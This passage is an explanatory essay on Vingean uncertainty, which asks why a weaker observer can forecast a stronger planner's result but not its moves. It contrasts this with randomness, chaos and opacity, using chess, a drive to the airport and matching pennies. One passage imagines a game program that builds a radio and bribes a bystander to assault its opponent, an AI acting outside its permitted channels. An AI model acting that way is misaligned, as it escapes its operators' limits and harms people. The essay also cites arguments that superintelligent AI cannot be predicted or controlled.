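# Uncertainty about a smarter planner compared with randomness, chaos, opacity and unknown capability

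## What it means for a system to be unpredictable

A system is unpredictable to an observer who cannot confidently predict what it will do. Roulette wheels, next month's weather, a lender's secret credit-scoring formula, a chess program stronger than any human and an untested new AI model are all unpredictable, but for different reasons. The reasons matter because each leaves different things predictable. Nobody can predict the next number on a fair roulette wheel, or anything else useful about that spin. An amateur playing the chess program cannot predict its next move either, but can be nearly certain of losing.

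Writers on AI call the amateur's condition Vingean uncertainty, after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who described how hard it is for authors to write about intelligences greater than their own. It is easy to mistake for noise or simple ignorance, and distinguishing the three requires a few concepts from probability theory and logic.

### Unpredictable to whom, and about what

Whether an event is predictable depends partly on what the observer knows. A die obeys ordinary mechanics, so its roll is deterministic given enough microscopic detail, as *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) points out. The roll is unpredictable only to people who lack that detail.

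Whether an observer can predict a system depends on computing power as much as on information. A pseudorandom generator uses a fixed rule to stretch a short secret number, the seed, into a long string of random-looking digits. Anyone who has the seed can reproduce every digit. Anyone else could try all possible seeds, but with a well-designed generator the search would take longer than a lifetime, so in practice they can't predict the digits. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) measures this dependence with "time-bounded entropy", the amount of unpredictable information that data hold for an observer with a given amount of computation. Some programs may allow no shortcut for anyone. In *Unpredictability of AI* (2019), Yampolskiy cites Stephen Wolfram's principle of computational irreducibility, which holds that the only way to learn what certain complex programs do is to run them, though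 he grants that statistical forecasts can still do better than chance.

A system's predictability also depends on the question. A forecaster in London who cannot say whether it will rain at noon on 10 July can still say that July will be warmer than January.

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which proposes predictability as a research field of its own, builds all of this into a definition. It takes a family of predictors F_b, limited by a budget b of computation, memory, time, data or parameters, and a result v that someone wants to know in advance, such as whether a journey ends safely. In simplified notation, the unpredictability of the system is the lowest average error that any predictor in the family can reach:

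Q = min over p̂ in F_b of E[ S(p̂, v) ]

Here p̂ stands for the probabilities that the predictor states, E for the average over cases, and S for a scoring rule that penalises probabilities far from what happened. The paper illustrates the formula with six imaginary self-driving systems that have the same expected performance, 62.5%, but differ in how predictable they are. System A does worse as the road gets more winding, and a one-variable formula predicts its failures well. Systems C and D respond to both bends and fog, so they are hard to predict for an observer who tracks only one of these, but not for one who tracks both. Simple formulas predict systems E and F poorly even when they use both variables.

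Under this definition, Q is zero for a planner that always achieves the best possible result, because the constant forecast "it will succeed" is always right. That forecast doesn't describe how the planner succeeds.

### Steps and outcomes

The essay *Belief in Intelligence* gives an everyday example of this. A visitor to an unfamiliar city gets a lift to the airport from a local friend. At each junction the visitor has no idea which way the car will go, but is confident that it will reach the airport. The visitor would be just as confident if the friend lived in another district and every turn were different.

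The visitor's forecast works for the end of the trip but not for any point in the middle, and it does not need the starting point as an input. Most forecasting works differently. An astronomer who wants the position of a planet next year starts from the current positions of the major bodies and runs a model forward step by step. Sometimes a formula gives the answer without the intermediate steps. If a coin on a table shows heads and someone turns it over once a minute, it will show heads after a hundred minutes. But that formula works equally well for minute 37.

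The visitor can be confident of reaching the airport only if the friend wants the visitor to catch the flight, plans well enough to get there, and knows the city. If any of these conditions fails, the visitor loses that confidence but knows as little about the turns as before.

Step prediction means saying in advance which individual action or state comes next, while outcome prediction means saying which class of final results will occur. The class may be enormous. "White wins" covers a vast number of final chess positions, but it also excludes a vast number of others, so a forecast of it can fail. The belief that Garry Kasparov plays better than a lesser grandmaster is therefore testable, even for someone who would guess the same next move for both. The friend at the wheel is a planner, a system that chooses actions by their expected effect on a goal. Outcome prediction without step prediction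 is characteristic of a competent planner whose goal the observer knows.

### Scoring a forecast

A forecast of the next step usually takes the form of a probability distribution: every action the system might take, with a probability beside each, adding up to 1. Once the system has acted, the forecaster's surprise has a natural measure. Surprisal is minus the logarithm of the probability p that the forecaster gave to what happened:

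surprisal = −log₂ p

With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit. An event at probability 1/2 costs 1 bit when it occurs, an event at 1/8 costs 3 bits, and an event that the forecaster thought certain costs nothing. Entropy is the average surprisal that forecasters should expect if their own probabilities are right:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Entropy is low when a forecast puts most of its probability on a few actions and high when it spreads probability over many. Entropy doesn't measure whether those probabilities were justified, so one also checks calibration, the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Forecasters are calibrated if events they give a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time, and likewise for every other probability they use.

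A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated without knowing anything about the player. White has 20 legal first moves in chess, and someone who knows only the rules can give each of them a probability of 5%. Exactly one of the 20 occurs in every game, so exactly 5% of these forecasts come true, whoever is playing. The forecast is the same for a world champion, a child and a machine that picks moves at random, and its entropy is log₂ 20, or 4.32 bits, the maximum for 20 options.

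Suppose a forecaster who has studied the player gives 60% to one move and divides the other 40% equally among the remaining 19. If those figures are calibrated, the average surprisal is 2.67 bits. If the favourite turns up only 30% of the time, the average surprisal rises to 4.12 bits, and the gap between the two figures reveals the forecaster's overconfidence. But a badly calibrated forecast can still be informative. This one does slightly better than the 4.32 bits of a perfectly calibrated forecaster who knows nothing about the player and gives all 20 moves equal probability.

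The same measures apply to outcomes. If an observer gives the stronger side a 95% chance of winning, a 4% chance of drawing and a 1% chance of losing, the observer's entropy over the result is 0.32 bits, out of a maximum of 1.58 for three outcomes. The same observer's entropy over the opening move of that game may be the full 4.32 bits.

### Chance in the world and ignorance in the observer

An older distinction in statistics separates aleatoric uncertainty, which is due to chance in the process itself, from epistemic uncertainty, which is due to something the observer does not know but could learn. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) explain the distinction and methods built on it in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*. They write that people long treated uncertainty as nearly the same thing as ordinary probability, and that practical uses of machine learning, with their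 safety requirements, have since raised new problems.

A biased coin illustrates the aleatoric part. If it lands heads 70% of the time, the best forecast for each toss is a 70% chance of heads. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* gives the average squared error of that forecast as 0.21. No amount of computing can reduce this error to zero if the toss depends only on chance.

That last condition matters a good deal. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) observes that someone who knew the full physical state of a tossed coin could predict the face better than chance, so the aleatoric uncertainty would become epistemic. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) concludes that analysts create the distinction when they decide how far to refine a model, and that nothing in the world fixes it. This seems right for coins, dice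 and most engineering. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* objects that this view has limits in fundamental physics, where the theory itself may contain irreducible chance, and that the word "aleatoric" therefore covers both uncertainty that a chosen model cannot resolve and uncertainty that nothing could resolve. Few practical forecasts depend on the second kind. A forecaster needs to know whether any information obtainable before the event would help.

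Researchers also disagree about what "epistemic uncertainty" means. *Machine Learning* (2025), a survey that compares usage across fields, notes that physicists usually apply the term to doubts about the underlying physics, whereas machine-learning researchers apply it to the parameters of a trained model. *Position* (2025), a critique of uncertainty measures for language-model agents, describes three rival definitions: disagreement among candidate models, the number of models that remain possible, and a case's distance from the training data. The same state of belief can be maximally uncertain under one definition and minimally uncertain under another. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) attributes the problem to using only two categories, aleatoric and epistemic, for the many concepts researchers need.

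### Knowing the rules without knowing the move

Ignorance that comes from not having done a calculation fits the scheme especially badly. A beginner who has learned the rules of chess has every fact needed to work out the best move in any position. The rules even settle whether White can force a win from the start, yet nobody knows the answer. No chance is involved, and no observation of the world would supply a missing fact.

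Logicians study the idealised agent who never has this problem. Standard epistemic logic, the formal theory of knowledge, contains a principle called K, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* writes in this form:

K(φ → ψ) → (Kφ → Kψ)

In standard epistemic logic, an agent that knows φ and knows that φ implies ψ also knows ψ. If the agent also knows every truth of logic, repeated use of this principle means that it knows everything that follows from what it knows. This is called logical omniscience. Rasmussen (2015), in *Dynamic Epistemic Logic and Logical Omniscience*, treats it as a defect of the theory because real reasoners have limited resources. A logically omniscient observer who had the code and inputs of a deterministic chess program would know its every move. Real observers can read the code and still not know the moves, so uncertainty about a better planner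 can remain even after full disclosure.

### Five kinds of unpredictability

With these concepts in place, five reasons for failing to predict a system come apart.

| Kind | What it is | Where it lies |
|---|---|---|
| Randomness | Runs of a process vary in ways that no information available beforehand would remove. | In the process |
| Chaos | A deterministic process makes tiny differences at the start grow exponentially. | In the process |
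| Opacity | An observer lacks access to, or understanding of, the process that produces the behaviour. | Between observer and system |
| Vingean uncertainty | An observer is unsure of a better planner's moves and confident of the result it will bring about. | Between observer and system |
| Capability uncertainty | An observer does not know how well a system can perform. | In the observer |

We can check the right-hand column by changing the observer while keeping the system the same. A chaotic process magnifies errors at the same rate whoever measures it, so a better instrument only delays the point at which detailed forecasts fail. A fair lottery draw is equally random for everyone who must bet before it takes place. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chance versus Randomness* warns against treating chance and randomness as interchangeable, and separates both from determinism and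 predictability.) Opacity, by contrast, can vanish when an engineer who understands the system replaces the observer, and Vingean uncertainty can vanish when the replacement is a player stronger than the system. Capability uncertainty ends when the same observer runs an informative test, even though the system hasn't changed and the observer hasn't become more skilled.

Unlike the other kinds of unpredictability, Vingean uncertainty requires the observer to have good reason to think the system is the better planner and to know its goal. Finding its moves baffling is not enough. *Vinge's Principle*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, describes how people who become surer of a chess program's strength become surer of the game's result but less sure of the program's next move. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* allows that people may also fail to foresee the strategies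 of an AI less competent than they are, because it searches where they do not look.

A system can be unpredictable in several ways at once. Suppose a programmer asks a new language model for a sorting routine. The model picks its words partly by chance, to a degree set by its temperature, and many models vary between runs even at temperature zero, according to *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025). Its billions of parameters are opaque to the programmer, and perhaps nobody has measured how well it handles long programs. If it is known to write better code than the programmer, the programmer can expect a working routine without being able to guess its lines. *Perceived System Predictability* (2026), which develops a scale for how predictable a system seems to its users, distinguishes having seen too little of a system from the system's own inconsistency,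 and rejects the idea that the two add up to a total the way variances do in statistics. For example, a user who has watched an erratic system three times may not yet know that it is erratic.

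## Uncertainty about a better planner

The idea that people cannot predict the moves of a mind better than their own began as a complaint about writing fiction. The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge tried to write a story about a superhuman intelligence, but the editor John Campbell rejected it with the words "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge told the anecdote in his collection *True Names and Other Dangers* (1987; SF Encyclopedia, "Vinge, Vernor"). He advised other writers to keep such characters offstage, or to show them as children, in disguise, or senile.

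Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, turned this into a rule, recorded in Arbital's *Vinge's Law*, that characters cannot be significantly smarter than their authors. An author who knew how such a character would think would be just as smart. Authors can cheat a little by planting the means of solving a puzzle in earlier chapters, picking only puzzles that the character can solve, or decreeing that a clever-looking plan works. Larry Niven, another science-fiction writer, observed that a character can solve in seconds a puzzle that took the author months. But the author still has to find the solution. The outcome of a plan is much easier to write, since any author can state that the heroine escaped from prison without knowing how she did it.

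In his essay *Technological Singularity*, Vinge described science-fiction writers who felt "an opaque wall across the future", beyond which their extrapolations led only to the unknowable. Yudkowsky accepted that people cannot predict a smarter mind's exact moves, but rejected Vinge's more sweeping conclusion. In his Arbital article *Vingean uncertainty*, he argues that people can know a good deal about minds smarter than their own, especially where their actions will lead.

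### Kasparov and Mr. G

Yudkowsky had worked out the idea in *Belief in Intelligence* (2008). He asks whether calling Garry Kasparov a highly intelligent chess player, while being unable to guess his moves, is just disguised ignorance. He imagines a game between Kasparov and a lesser grandmaster, "Mr. G". In any position, Yudkowsky can only guess the best move he himself can find, whichever player is to move, so their moves give him no evidence about which is stronger.

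His opinion of Kasparov's skill shows only in his forecast of the result. The better he thinks Kasparov is, the more probability he puts on "Kasparov wins" rather than on a draw or a win for Mr. G.

An amateur could test such a belief using the results of games. Suppose, with invented figures, that Kasparov wins 50% of their games, draws 40% and loses 10% if he is the better player, but wins 25%, draws 50% and loses 25% if the two are equal. If he is better, each result gives the amateur 0.24 bits of evidence on average, so about 18 games bring the odds to 20 to 1. All of this evidence comes from the results, and none from the perhaps 700 moves Kasparov makes in those games.

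An amateur with a computer can judge a chess player's skill from the moves better than an unaided amateur can. Chess programs running on ordinary hardware are now vastly stronger than any human, according to *Four Data Science Curveballs*, a presentation that measures human players by how often they choose the program's preferred move. A related presentation, *Scoping the Mind With Turing's Chess Machine*, describes a model in which the probability of a move depends on its value compared with the alternatives and on the player's Elo rating, a number that summarises playing strength. Such a model assigns different probabilities to the moves of a world champion and a lesser grandmaster, so each move is evidence of the player's strength.

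### What the forecast of the result depends on

The visitor can't predict which way their friend will turn at each junction on the drive to the airport, much as the amateur can't predict each move. With 15 junctions and three possible directions at each, there are about 14 million sequences of turns. If they all seem equally likely to the visitor, the entropy over the route is 23.8 bits, while the entropy over whether they will reach the airport is close to zero.

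The visitor's three conditions for confidence in the friend, together with one that matters more in chess than on the road, are the premises of outcome prediction. The forecast goes wrong in a different way when each one fails:

1. The observer knows the planner's goal. If the friend is secretly driving to a surprise party, the car will still end up where the friend wants it, but the visitor will name the wrong place. Likewise, a grandmaster who is letting a child win will lose.
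2. The planner is competent enough to reach the goal. A well-meaning friend who cannot plan a route may miss the flight, and the visitor can then forecast the attempt but not the arrival.
3. The planner knows enough about the domain. Yudkowsky calls this a relation between the friend and the city, and the visitor can believe in it without knowing a single street. It fails if the friend moved there last week, or hasn't heard that the bridge is closed.
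4. Nobody stronger is working against the planner. Kasparov met the first three conditions in 1997 and still lost a match to Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. A bad enough starting position has the same effect, since even a world champion usually loses to a competent player after starting without a queen.

Doubts about the premises add up. A visitor who is 95% sure of each of the four premises, and treats them as independent, should be only 81% sure that all of them are true.

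An observer who doesn't know a planner's goal can still make some forecasts. On Arbital, Yudkowsky imagines people who find a giant alien machine with superconducting cables. They could infer that its makers were very capable and wanted to move electrical energy efficiently, without learning what the energy was for. An observer can also guess the goal from the planner's record. If its past actions all led to results that fit one short description, that description is a reasonable guess at the goal, and similar results are a reasonable forecast. The guess can be wrong when several goals would have produced the same record.

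None of the four premises is about the observer's own ability. The friend must be good enough for the drive but doesn't have to be a better planner than the visitor. Their relative skill matters only for predicting the steps.

### Why exact prediction takes equal skill

Anyone who could always predict Deep Blue's moves could play at least as well as Deep Blue by making those moves. A weaker player therefore cannot always predict them.

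In the work on unpredictability discussed earlier, Yampolskiy turned this argument into a proof by contradiction about superintelligence, meaning a system smarter than any person. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) repeats the proof: a person who accurately predicted such a system's decisions could make the same decisions, and would then be as smart as the system, which contradicts the definition. The proof rules out only precise and consistent prediction, so someone might still correctly predict nine out of ten of a better player's moves and lose because of the tenth.

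Amateurs can predict quite a lot about Kasparov's play. In *Expected Creative Surprises*, a 2008 companion essay, Yudkowsky calls himself a very weak chess player but notes that Kasparov is more likely to open by advancing his king's pawn two squares than by advancing his king's knight's pawn. An amateur can also predict that Kasparov won't allow a checkmate on the next move if he can avoid it and, less reliably, that he won't leave his queen where an opponent can take it.

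Equal skill is necessary for exact prediction but doesn't guarantee it. Evenly matched grandmasters often surprise each other. The same essay observes that a perfect forecaster would have to reproduce the opponent's thought processes, including the mistakes, which is a problem in psychology more than in chess.

A reader of Arbital objected that a patient person could predict Deep Blue's every move by working through its program on paper. Yudkowsky's statement of the principle allows for this, since it covers only predictions made "without machine aid". The objection also leaves the argument intact, because a person with enough paper and centuries to spare could use the same method to play as well as Deep Blue, though not within the time limit of a game.

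Designers of a strong program are in the amateur's position. Deep Blue's programmers gave up the ability to foresee its moves when they made it better at chess than themselves, but they still knew how it chose them. They could not argue "it will play m, and m is a good move". They could argue in general terms:

for every move m, if the program plays m, then m is a good move

A designer can believe this because the program searches many continuations and picks the move that scores best. *Embedded Agency* (2019) discusses the same kind of reasoning, called Vingean reflection, for agents that must trust their future selves or successors. The paper compares this reasoning to planning a driving route before visiting a new city, without planning each step. A logically omniscient agent would not need it, because if it knew that its future choices would be rational, it would also know what they would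 be. The formal results the paper reports cover only limited kinds of agent, such as those that accept any result above a threshold.

### What a surprising move reveals

Suppose an amateur expects Kasparov to make a natural move, x, and he gives up his queen instead. Write V(m) for Kasparov's own estimate of his chances after move m. If he always plays the best move he can find, he plays the sacrifice z only when

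V(z) > V(y) for every other legal move y

The amateur learns that Kasparov rated the sacrifice above x and every other available move. Either x is worse than it looked, or the sacrifice is better. Yudkowsky argues on Arbital that the sacrifice is usually better than it looked, because a bad-looking move has to beat every alternative, and the amateur is unlikely to have overrated them all.

Suppose the amateur thinks that move x wins for Kasparov 60% of the time. The queen sacrifice wins only 5% of the time, unless it starts a hidden combination that wins 90% of the time. The amateur thinks there is a 5% chance that such a combination exists. Before the move, the amateur should put Kasparov's chances of winning at 61.5%. If Kasparov sacrifices the queen, the amateur should raise that to 90%, because Kasparov would do so only if the combination existed. This is why Yudkowsky writes in *Expected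 Creative Surprises* that he groans when a superior player surprises him, and that greater surprise makes him more confident of losing.

That last claim is too general, because a surprising move may have no hidden value. Suppose instead that the amateur is unsure about x, which wins 60% of the time, or only 10% if it has a hidden flaw. The amateur gives the flaw a 5% chance, and the alternative is a retreat that wins 30% of the time. If Kasparov retreats, the amateur should conclude that the flaw is real and lower the estimate of Kasparov's chances from 57.5% to 30%.

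Having several good alternatives makes the second kind of case rarer. If five natural moves each had an independent 5% chance of a flaw, all five would be flawed in about one in three million positions. But flaws in chess moves are rarely independent, because a single threat by the opponent can spoil every natural move at once. An ugly defensive move by a strong player may therefore mean the player is in trouble. A surprising move shows that the planner saw something the observer missed, which may be an opportunity or a danger.

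The inference also depends on how sure the observer is that the planner is competent. Suppose strong players make a move this odd in 2% of positions and weak players in 10%. An observer who was 99% sure of facing a strong player should still be 95% sure after seeing such a move. An observer who was 50% sure should drop to 17%, and should probably read the move as a blunder. The inference fails completely against a machine that draws its moves at random from the observer's own forecast. A software fault can also produce an odd move, and apparently did in Deep Blue's 1997 match.

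### Pinballs and thermostats

Some readers of *Belief in Intelligence* doubted that intelligence was special in producing a predictable outcome by an unpredictable path. A commenter called Nominull pointed out that a pinball's path off the bumpers is very hard to calculate, yet everyone knows that gravity, which isn't intelligent, will bring the ball to the hole at the bottom.

Other readers replied that people predict the pinball by thinking about its steps, but too quickly to notice. From nearly every point the ball can go lower, so it keeps going until it can't. Raising the hole or putting a barrier around it would change the forecast. One reader proposed a simplified machine in which the ball falls through tubes and goes left or right at random at each junction. Anyone who knows the chances at each junction can work out where the ball will finish without assuming a goal. If the machine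 has 20 rows and the ball sticks in a row one time in a thousand, it reaches the bottom 98% of the time.

The same method fails when an amateur applies it to Kasparov. The amateur's probabilities for individual moves, multiplied over a whole game, imply that Kasparov will often blunder. To predict the result, the amateur must also use the fact that Kasparov is trying to win. The problem lies in the amateur's forecasts. Someone who knew the true probability of every move by both players in every position could calculate the result from those probabilities alone.

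Planners also take detours. A driver may head away from the airport to reach a faster road, and a chess player may give up a queen to force checkmate. One commenter noted that gravity, by contrast, doesn't make water flow uphill a little so that it can flow downhill a lot later.

A commenter named Richard raised a harder case, that of a thermostat. If he sets it to 20°C, he can predict the room's temperature indefinitely, but he can't predict when the heating will switch on, because that depends on the weather and on how many people are in the room. He saw nothing mysterious in this and thought Kasparov and the driver were further examples. He argued that in all three cases the actions vary with the circumstances, but the result stays constant because something selects the actions to produce it. He added that an observer can detect a control system inside a sealed box by seeing varying actions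 produce a constant result.

Richard's argument distinguishes the thermostat from the pinball, and it also shows that intelligent systems aren't the only ones whose outcomes can be predicted. Its four premises apply to the thermostat too: the owner must know the setting, the heater must be powerful enough, the sensor must work, and the windows must not be left open in winter.

A thermostat is not a better planner than its owner. An owner who can read the room temperature and knows the rule "heat below 20°C" can predict every switch, whereas an amateur watching Kasparov play chess sees the whole board and knows all the rules but still cannot predict his moves. A basic thermostat isn't strictly a planner, since it responds to the present temperature without estimating future effects. *Meaning and Agency* (2023), an essay that tries to define what it is to see something as an agent, mentions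 a smarter thermostat that picks whichever setting has the higher expected value for the whole house. That device would be a planner, though an owner with the same data might well plan as well as it does. Where to draw the line between planners and other systems may partly depend on the observer. *Grokking the Intentional Stance* summarises the philosopher Daniel Dennett's position that no observer-independent fact settles whether a system is an agent, but that how well a given observer can predict the system by treating it as one is a matter of fact.

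| System | What an observer needs to predict the steps | What an observer needs to predict the result |
|---|---|---|
| Pinball | The ball's exact speed and angle | That the ball rolls downhill and rarely sticks |
| Thermostat | Readings of the room temperature | The setting, and a heater that can cope |
| Driver | A map, the traffic and the driver's habits | The destination, and a driver who can find it |
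| Kasparov | Chess skill at least equal to his | That he wants to win and outclasses his opponent |

The Kasparov example shows the effect of better planning more clearly than the driver example does, because both chess players have the same information. Much of the visitor's uncertainty about the turns comes from not knowing the city, and a visitor with a good map might plan the route as well as the driver does.

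### Copying the planner's choice

Yudkowsky once proposed measuring a planner by comparing its results with a baseline. In the airport case, the baseline is a friend who turns at random at each junction. If only one of the 14 million sequences of turns reaches the airport in time, arriving on time is a very strong result. *Meaning and Agency* objects that this baseline is artificial, because the visitor expects the friend to make turns that look random and still arrive on time. The visitor can construct the baseline only by first recognising the friend as a planner and then removing the friend's purpose while keeping everything else.

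The essay's alternative is "endorsement". Let P₁ stand for Alice's probabilities and P₂ for Bob's. Alice endorses Bob's belief about X when

P₁(X | "P₂(X) = p") = p

If Alice learned that Bob gives X a probability of p, she would give it the same probability. This happens when Bob has looked at a tossed coin and Alice hasn't. A similar definition applies to choices. Alice sees Bob as pursuing a goal if, given that goal herself, she would pick whichever option she learned he had picked. If an amateur playing Kasparov's side of the board learned what move he would make, they would drop their own idea and play his. The amateur doesn't need to predict the move to have this attitude, so it fairly describes trusting a planner one cannot predict.

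One commenter raised the pinball objection again, using the example of erosion. People can predict that mountains will wear down even if they know little about rock chemistry. The commenter saw this as something like endorsement, but noted that a mountain has no probabilities to adopt. The commenter also found the definition too narrow, since children are clearly agents even though adults do everything more competently. The essay's author answered that children do surprise adults in pursuit of their own goals, and that one can also judge them from the standpoint of an observer with less time or data. The narrowness is a problem for a general theory of agency, but it does little harm to an account of Vingean uncertainty, which concerns only planners that the observer has reason to think are better.

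### Games with nothing left to work out

Better planning gives no advantage against an observer who knows perfect play. Arbital points out that even a flawless tic-tac-toe player can only draw against someone who knows the basic strategy, because that person also plays perfectly. The person may not be able to guess whether the flawless player will open in the centre or in a corner, but every opening square leads to a draw with correct play, so neither choice gives the flawless player a hidden advantage.

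To predict a perfect player's moves, the observer has to know the game's solution personally. Computer scientists solved checkers in 2007 and showed that perfect play by both sides ends in a draw, but a person without their database still cannot foresee a perfect program's moves. The game must also be closed, so that players cannot act outside its rules. Yudkowsky imagines a tic-tac-toe program that turns some of its transistors into a radio, gets onto the internet and offers a bystander twenty thousand dollars to punch its opponent. Knowing how to play tic-tac-toe perfectly would not help the opponent predict this.

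## How a random player differs from a better planner

Suppose an amateur looks at each position in a chess game and writes down how likely Deep Blue would be to make each legal move. A second computer then picks its moves at random using those probabilities, so it plays a move the amateur rated at 30% in 30% of cases. Arbital calls this player RandomBlue. In Yudkowsky's original 2008 version, the computer used his own guesses about Kasparov's moves, and he named it "Randomized Yudkowsky-Kasparov".

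In any position, the amateur has the same forecast for RandomBlue's move as for Deep Blue's. But the amateur should expect to lose to Deep Blue, while Yudkowsky was confident that he could easily beat his random player.

### A ten-turn game

A game much simpler than chess shows how large the difference can be. It lasts ten turns, and on each turn the player chooses between two moves, A and B. One move keeps a win possible and the other makes it impossible. The right move changes from turn to turn, and the observer can't tell which it is, so they assign each move a probability of 50%. The observer's surprisal is 1 bit per turn, or 10 bits per game, whoever is playing.

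If the player makes a mistake with probability e on each turn, then

P(win) = (1 − e)¹⁰

A planner that never errs wins every game. A planner that errs 2% of the time wins about 82% of its games. A player that tosses a coin errs half the time and wins 1 game in 1,024.

An observer who knows which move is better can predict the planners much more accurately than the coin-tosser. This observer's average surprisal is 0.14 bits a turn against the planner that errs 2% of the time and zero against the perfect planner. Against the coin-tosser it stays at 1 bit, because the coin-tosser's choice doesn't depend on which move is better.

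### What the move probabilities leave out

The ten turns allow 1,024 sequences of moves, and only one of them wins. The weaker observer gives every sequence a probability of 1 in 1,024 for both the perfect planner and the coin-tosser, so the two forecasts agree about whole sequences as well as single moves. They differ only in how likely each player is to win. The observer believes that the planner will play the winning sequence, whatever it is, and that the coin-tosser will play it only by luck.

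A logically omniscient observer could not hold both beliefs. The observer would know the winning sequence, say ABBABAAABB, so the probability of a win would be the probability of that sequence. Two players with the same move probabilities would then have the same chance of winning. To be sure that the planner will win, the observer would have to predict exactly those ten moves.

The amateur chess player is in the weaker observer's position. As Arbital explains, the amateur's move probabilities don't fully capture their beliefs about how the game will end, because the amateur lacks the computing power to follow those probabilities through every possible game.

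In chess, the rules and the board already determine which moves win, so an observer can be sure of the outcome but unsure of the moves only if they are not logically omniscient, meaning they can't work out everything that follows from what they know. On the drive to the airport, lacking a map has the same effect, so even a logically omniscient visitor who had never seen the city's streets could be sure of the arrival but unsure of the turns.

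### Reading a surprising move

An unlikely move by Deep Blue is usually bad news for the amateur, but according to Arbital, the amateur should expect to win sooner if RandomBlue makes the same move.

The queen sacrifice from the previous section shows the size of the effect. It wins 90% of the time if a hidden combination exists, which the amateur thinks 5% likely, and 5% of the time otherwise. Kasparov's sacrifice revealed the combination. The random copy sacrifices its queen in one such position in 20, whether or not the combination exists. Its sacrifice is no evidence of a combination, so the estimate of its chances is

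0.05 × 90% + 0.95 × 5% ≈ 9%

Even 9% is an overestimate, because it assumes that a competent player takes over for the rest of the game, whereas the copy would have to find the follow-up moves by luck as well.

### How good the copy can be

Yudkowsky wrote that his random player would sometimes make terrible moves that the real Kasparov never would, such as opening by moving the king's knight's pawn two squares. Several readers objected that if Kasparov never makes a move, a calibrated forecaster gives it a probability close to zero, so the random player would almost never make it either. One reader compared Yudkowsky's claim to Moore's paradox, in which someone asserts something while denying that they believe it.

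The objection is right that calibration makes the copy play each kind of move about as often as Kasparov does, but it doesn't ensure that the copy plays them in the right positions. Suppose a calibrated amateur gives a queen sacrifice a 2% chance in each of 1,000 positions. Kasparov then sacrifices his queen in about 20 of them, all positions where the sacrifice works. The copy also sacrifices its queen in about 20, but it picks them at random, and on average fewer than one of its choices coincides with his. Nearly all the others just lose a queen. At 2% a move, a 40-move game has a 55% chance of containing at least one such blunder.

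Yudkowsky also claimed that the copy would play far worse than he did, even though it uses the same chess knowledge. He would always play the best move he saw, while the copy would play it only some of the time. The ten-turn game supports this claim. Suppose an observer's favourite move is right on a share q of turns, and the observer gives it probability q, which is calibrated against a perfect planner. An observer who always plays the favourite is right with probability q on each turn. The copy plays the favourite with probability q and the other move otherwise, so it is right with probability q² + (1 − q)².

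| How often the observer's favourite is right | Games the observer wins | Games the copy wins |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 2.8% | 0.4% |
| 90% | 35% | 14% |
| 99% | 90% | 82% |

The copy gets stronger as the observer does. One commenter imagined a version that chooses its moves using Kasparov's forecasts of his own moves, and expected it to beat any ordinary player. If Kasparov could solve chess, his forecasts could assign 100% probability to a correct move every time, and the copy would play as well as he did.

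Another commenter suspected that RandomBlue is weak because it draws one move at a time, so it might begin one plan and then draw a move that belongs to another. A reader who knew chess programs replied that most of them also carry no strategy from one move to the next, yet they compete with the best humans. A strong program doesn't need a stored plan because it can find the same combination again on its next turn, but RandomBlue might not draw the next move of that combination.

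### Opponents who reliably lose

Yudkowsky described the combination of unpredictable actions and a predictable outcome as special to intelligence. A commenter pointed out that an opponent who picks legal moves at random has the same property. Observers can't predict the opponent's next move but can predict that the opponent will lose, and each very bad move makes the loss more certain.

The loss is close to certain. In the online discussion *Chess Elo of random play*, a contributor puts the random mover's rating at roughly 477. The figure depends on the opponents used to estimate it, which were versions of the chess program Stockfish weakened by mixing in random moves. If the rating is accurate, the random mover would score about one point in every 360 games against a club player rated 1500.

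The commenter's example shows that a predictable result isn't enough to identify a planner. The result must also further the system's goal. Deep Blue's wins do, because its programmers built it to win, but the random player's predictable losses don't serve any goal it has.

A planner might aim to lose, like the grandmaster who lets a child win. In the ten-turn game, such a planner loses every time and the coin-tosser loses 1,023 times in 1,024, so their results are almost identical. But suppose the rules change so that one right move in ten turns is enough to win. The coin-tosser chooses its moves as before and now wins 1,023 games in 1,024, while the planner changes its moves and still loses every game. An observer can predict the coin-tosser's result by counting how many sequences win, and the planner's result by knowing its goal.

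### Chance as a strategy

Good planners sometimes choose at random on purpose. In the game of matching pennies, two players, Even and Odd, each secretly turn a coin to heads or tails and then reveal it. Even wins a penny from Odd if the coins match, and Odd wins a penny from Even if they differ. If Even plays heads with probability p and Odd with probability q, Even's average winnings per round are

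(2p − 1)(2q − 1)

When Odd plays heads exactly half the time, the second bracket is zero, so Even gains nothing on average whatever p is. No opponent, however clever, can do better unless it can predict the individual choices. For example, if Odd uses a pseudorandom generator and Even works out the seed, Even can win every round. Odd can't gain on average either, so an observer who knows that Even is a far better planner should still expect the two to finish about level.

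Game theorists call a plan that assigns probabilities to actions a mixed strategy. Predictable players need one because a clever opponent can exploit any pattern. If Odd plays heads 60% of the time, an Even who always plays heads gains 20 pennies per 100 rounds on average. People trying to randomise tend to switch between heads and tails too often, which lets a skilled opponent guess right more than half the time.

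The best probabilities depend on the payoffs. Suppose Odd must pay 7 pennies instead of 1 when both coins show heads. If Odd keeps playing 50-50, Even can play heads every time and gain an average of 3 pennies a round. Odd does best to play heads only 20% of the time, which limits Even to an average of 0.6 pennies a round. Odd still chooses at random each round, but with probabilities it has calculated.

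Football penalties resemble matching pennies, since the kicker wants to shoot to one side while the goalkeeper dives to the other. Most kickers have a stronger side, so the best mixture isn't exactly 50-50. Economists who analysed professional penalties found no significant departure from the mixtures that game theory recommends. A goalkeeper may therefore be unable to predict which side a good kicker will choose, even though the kicker is obviously trying to score.

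### Random samples inside a search

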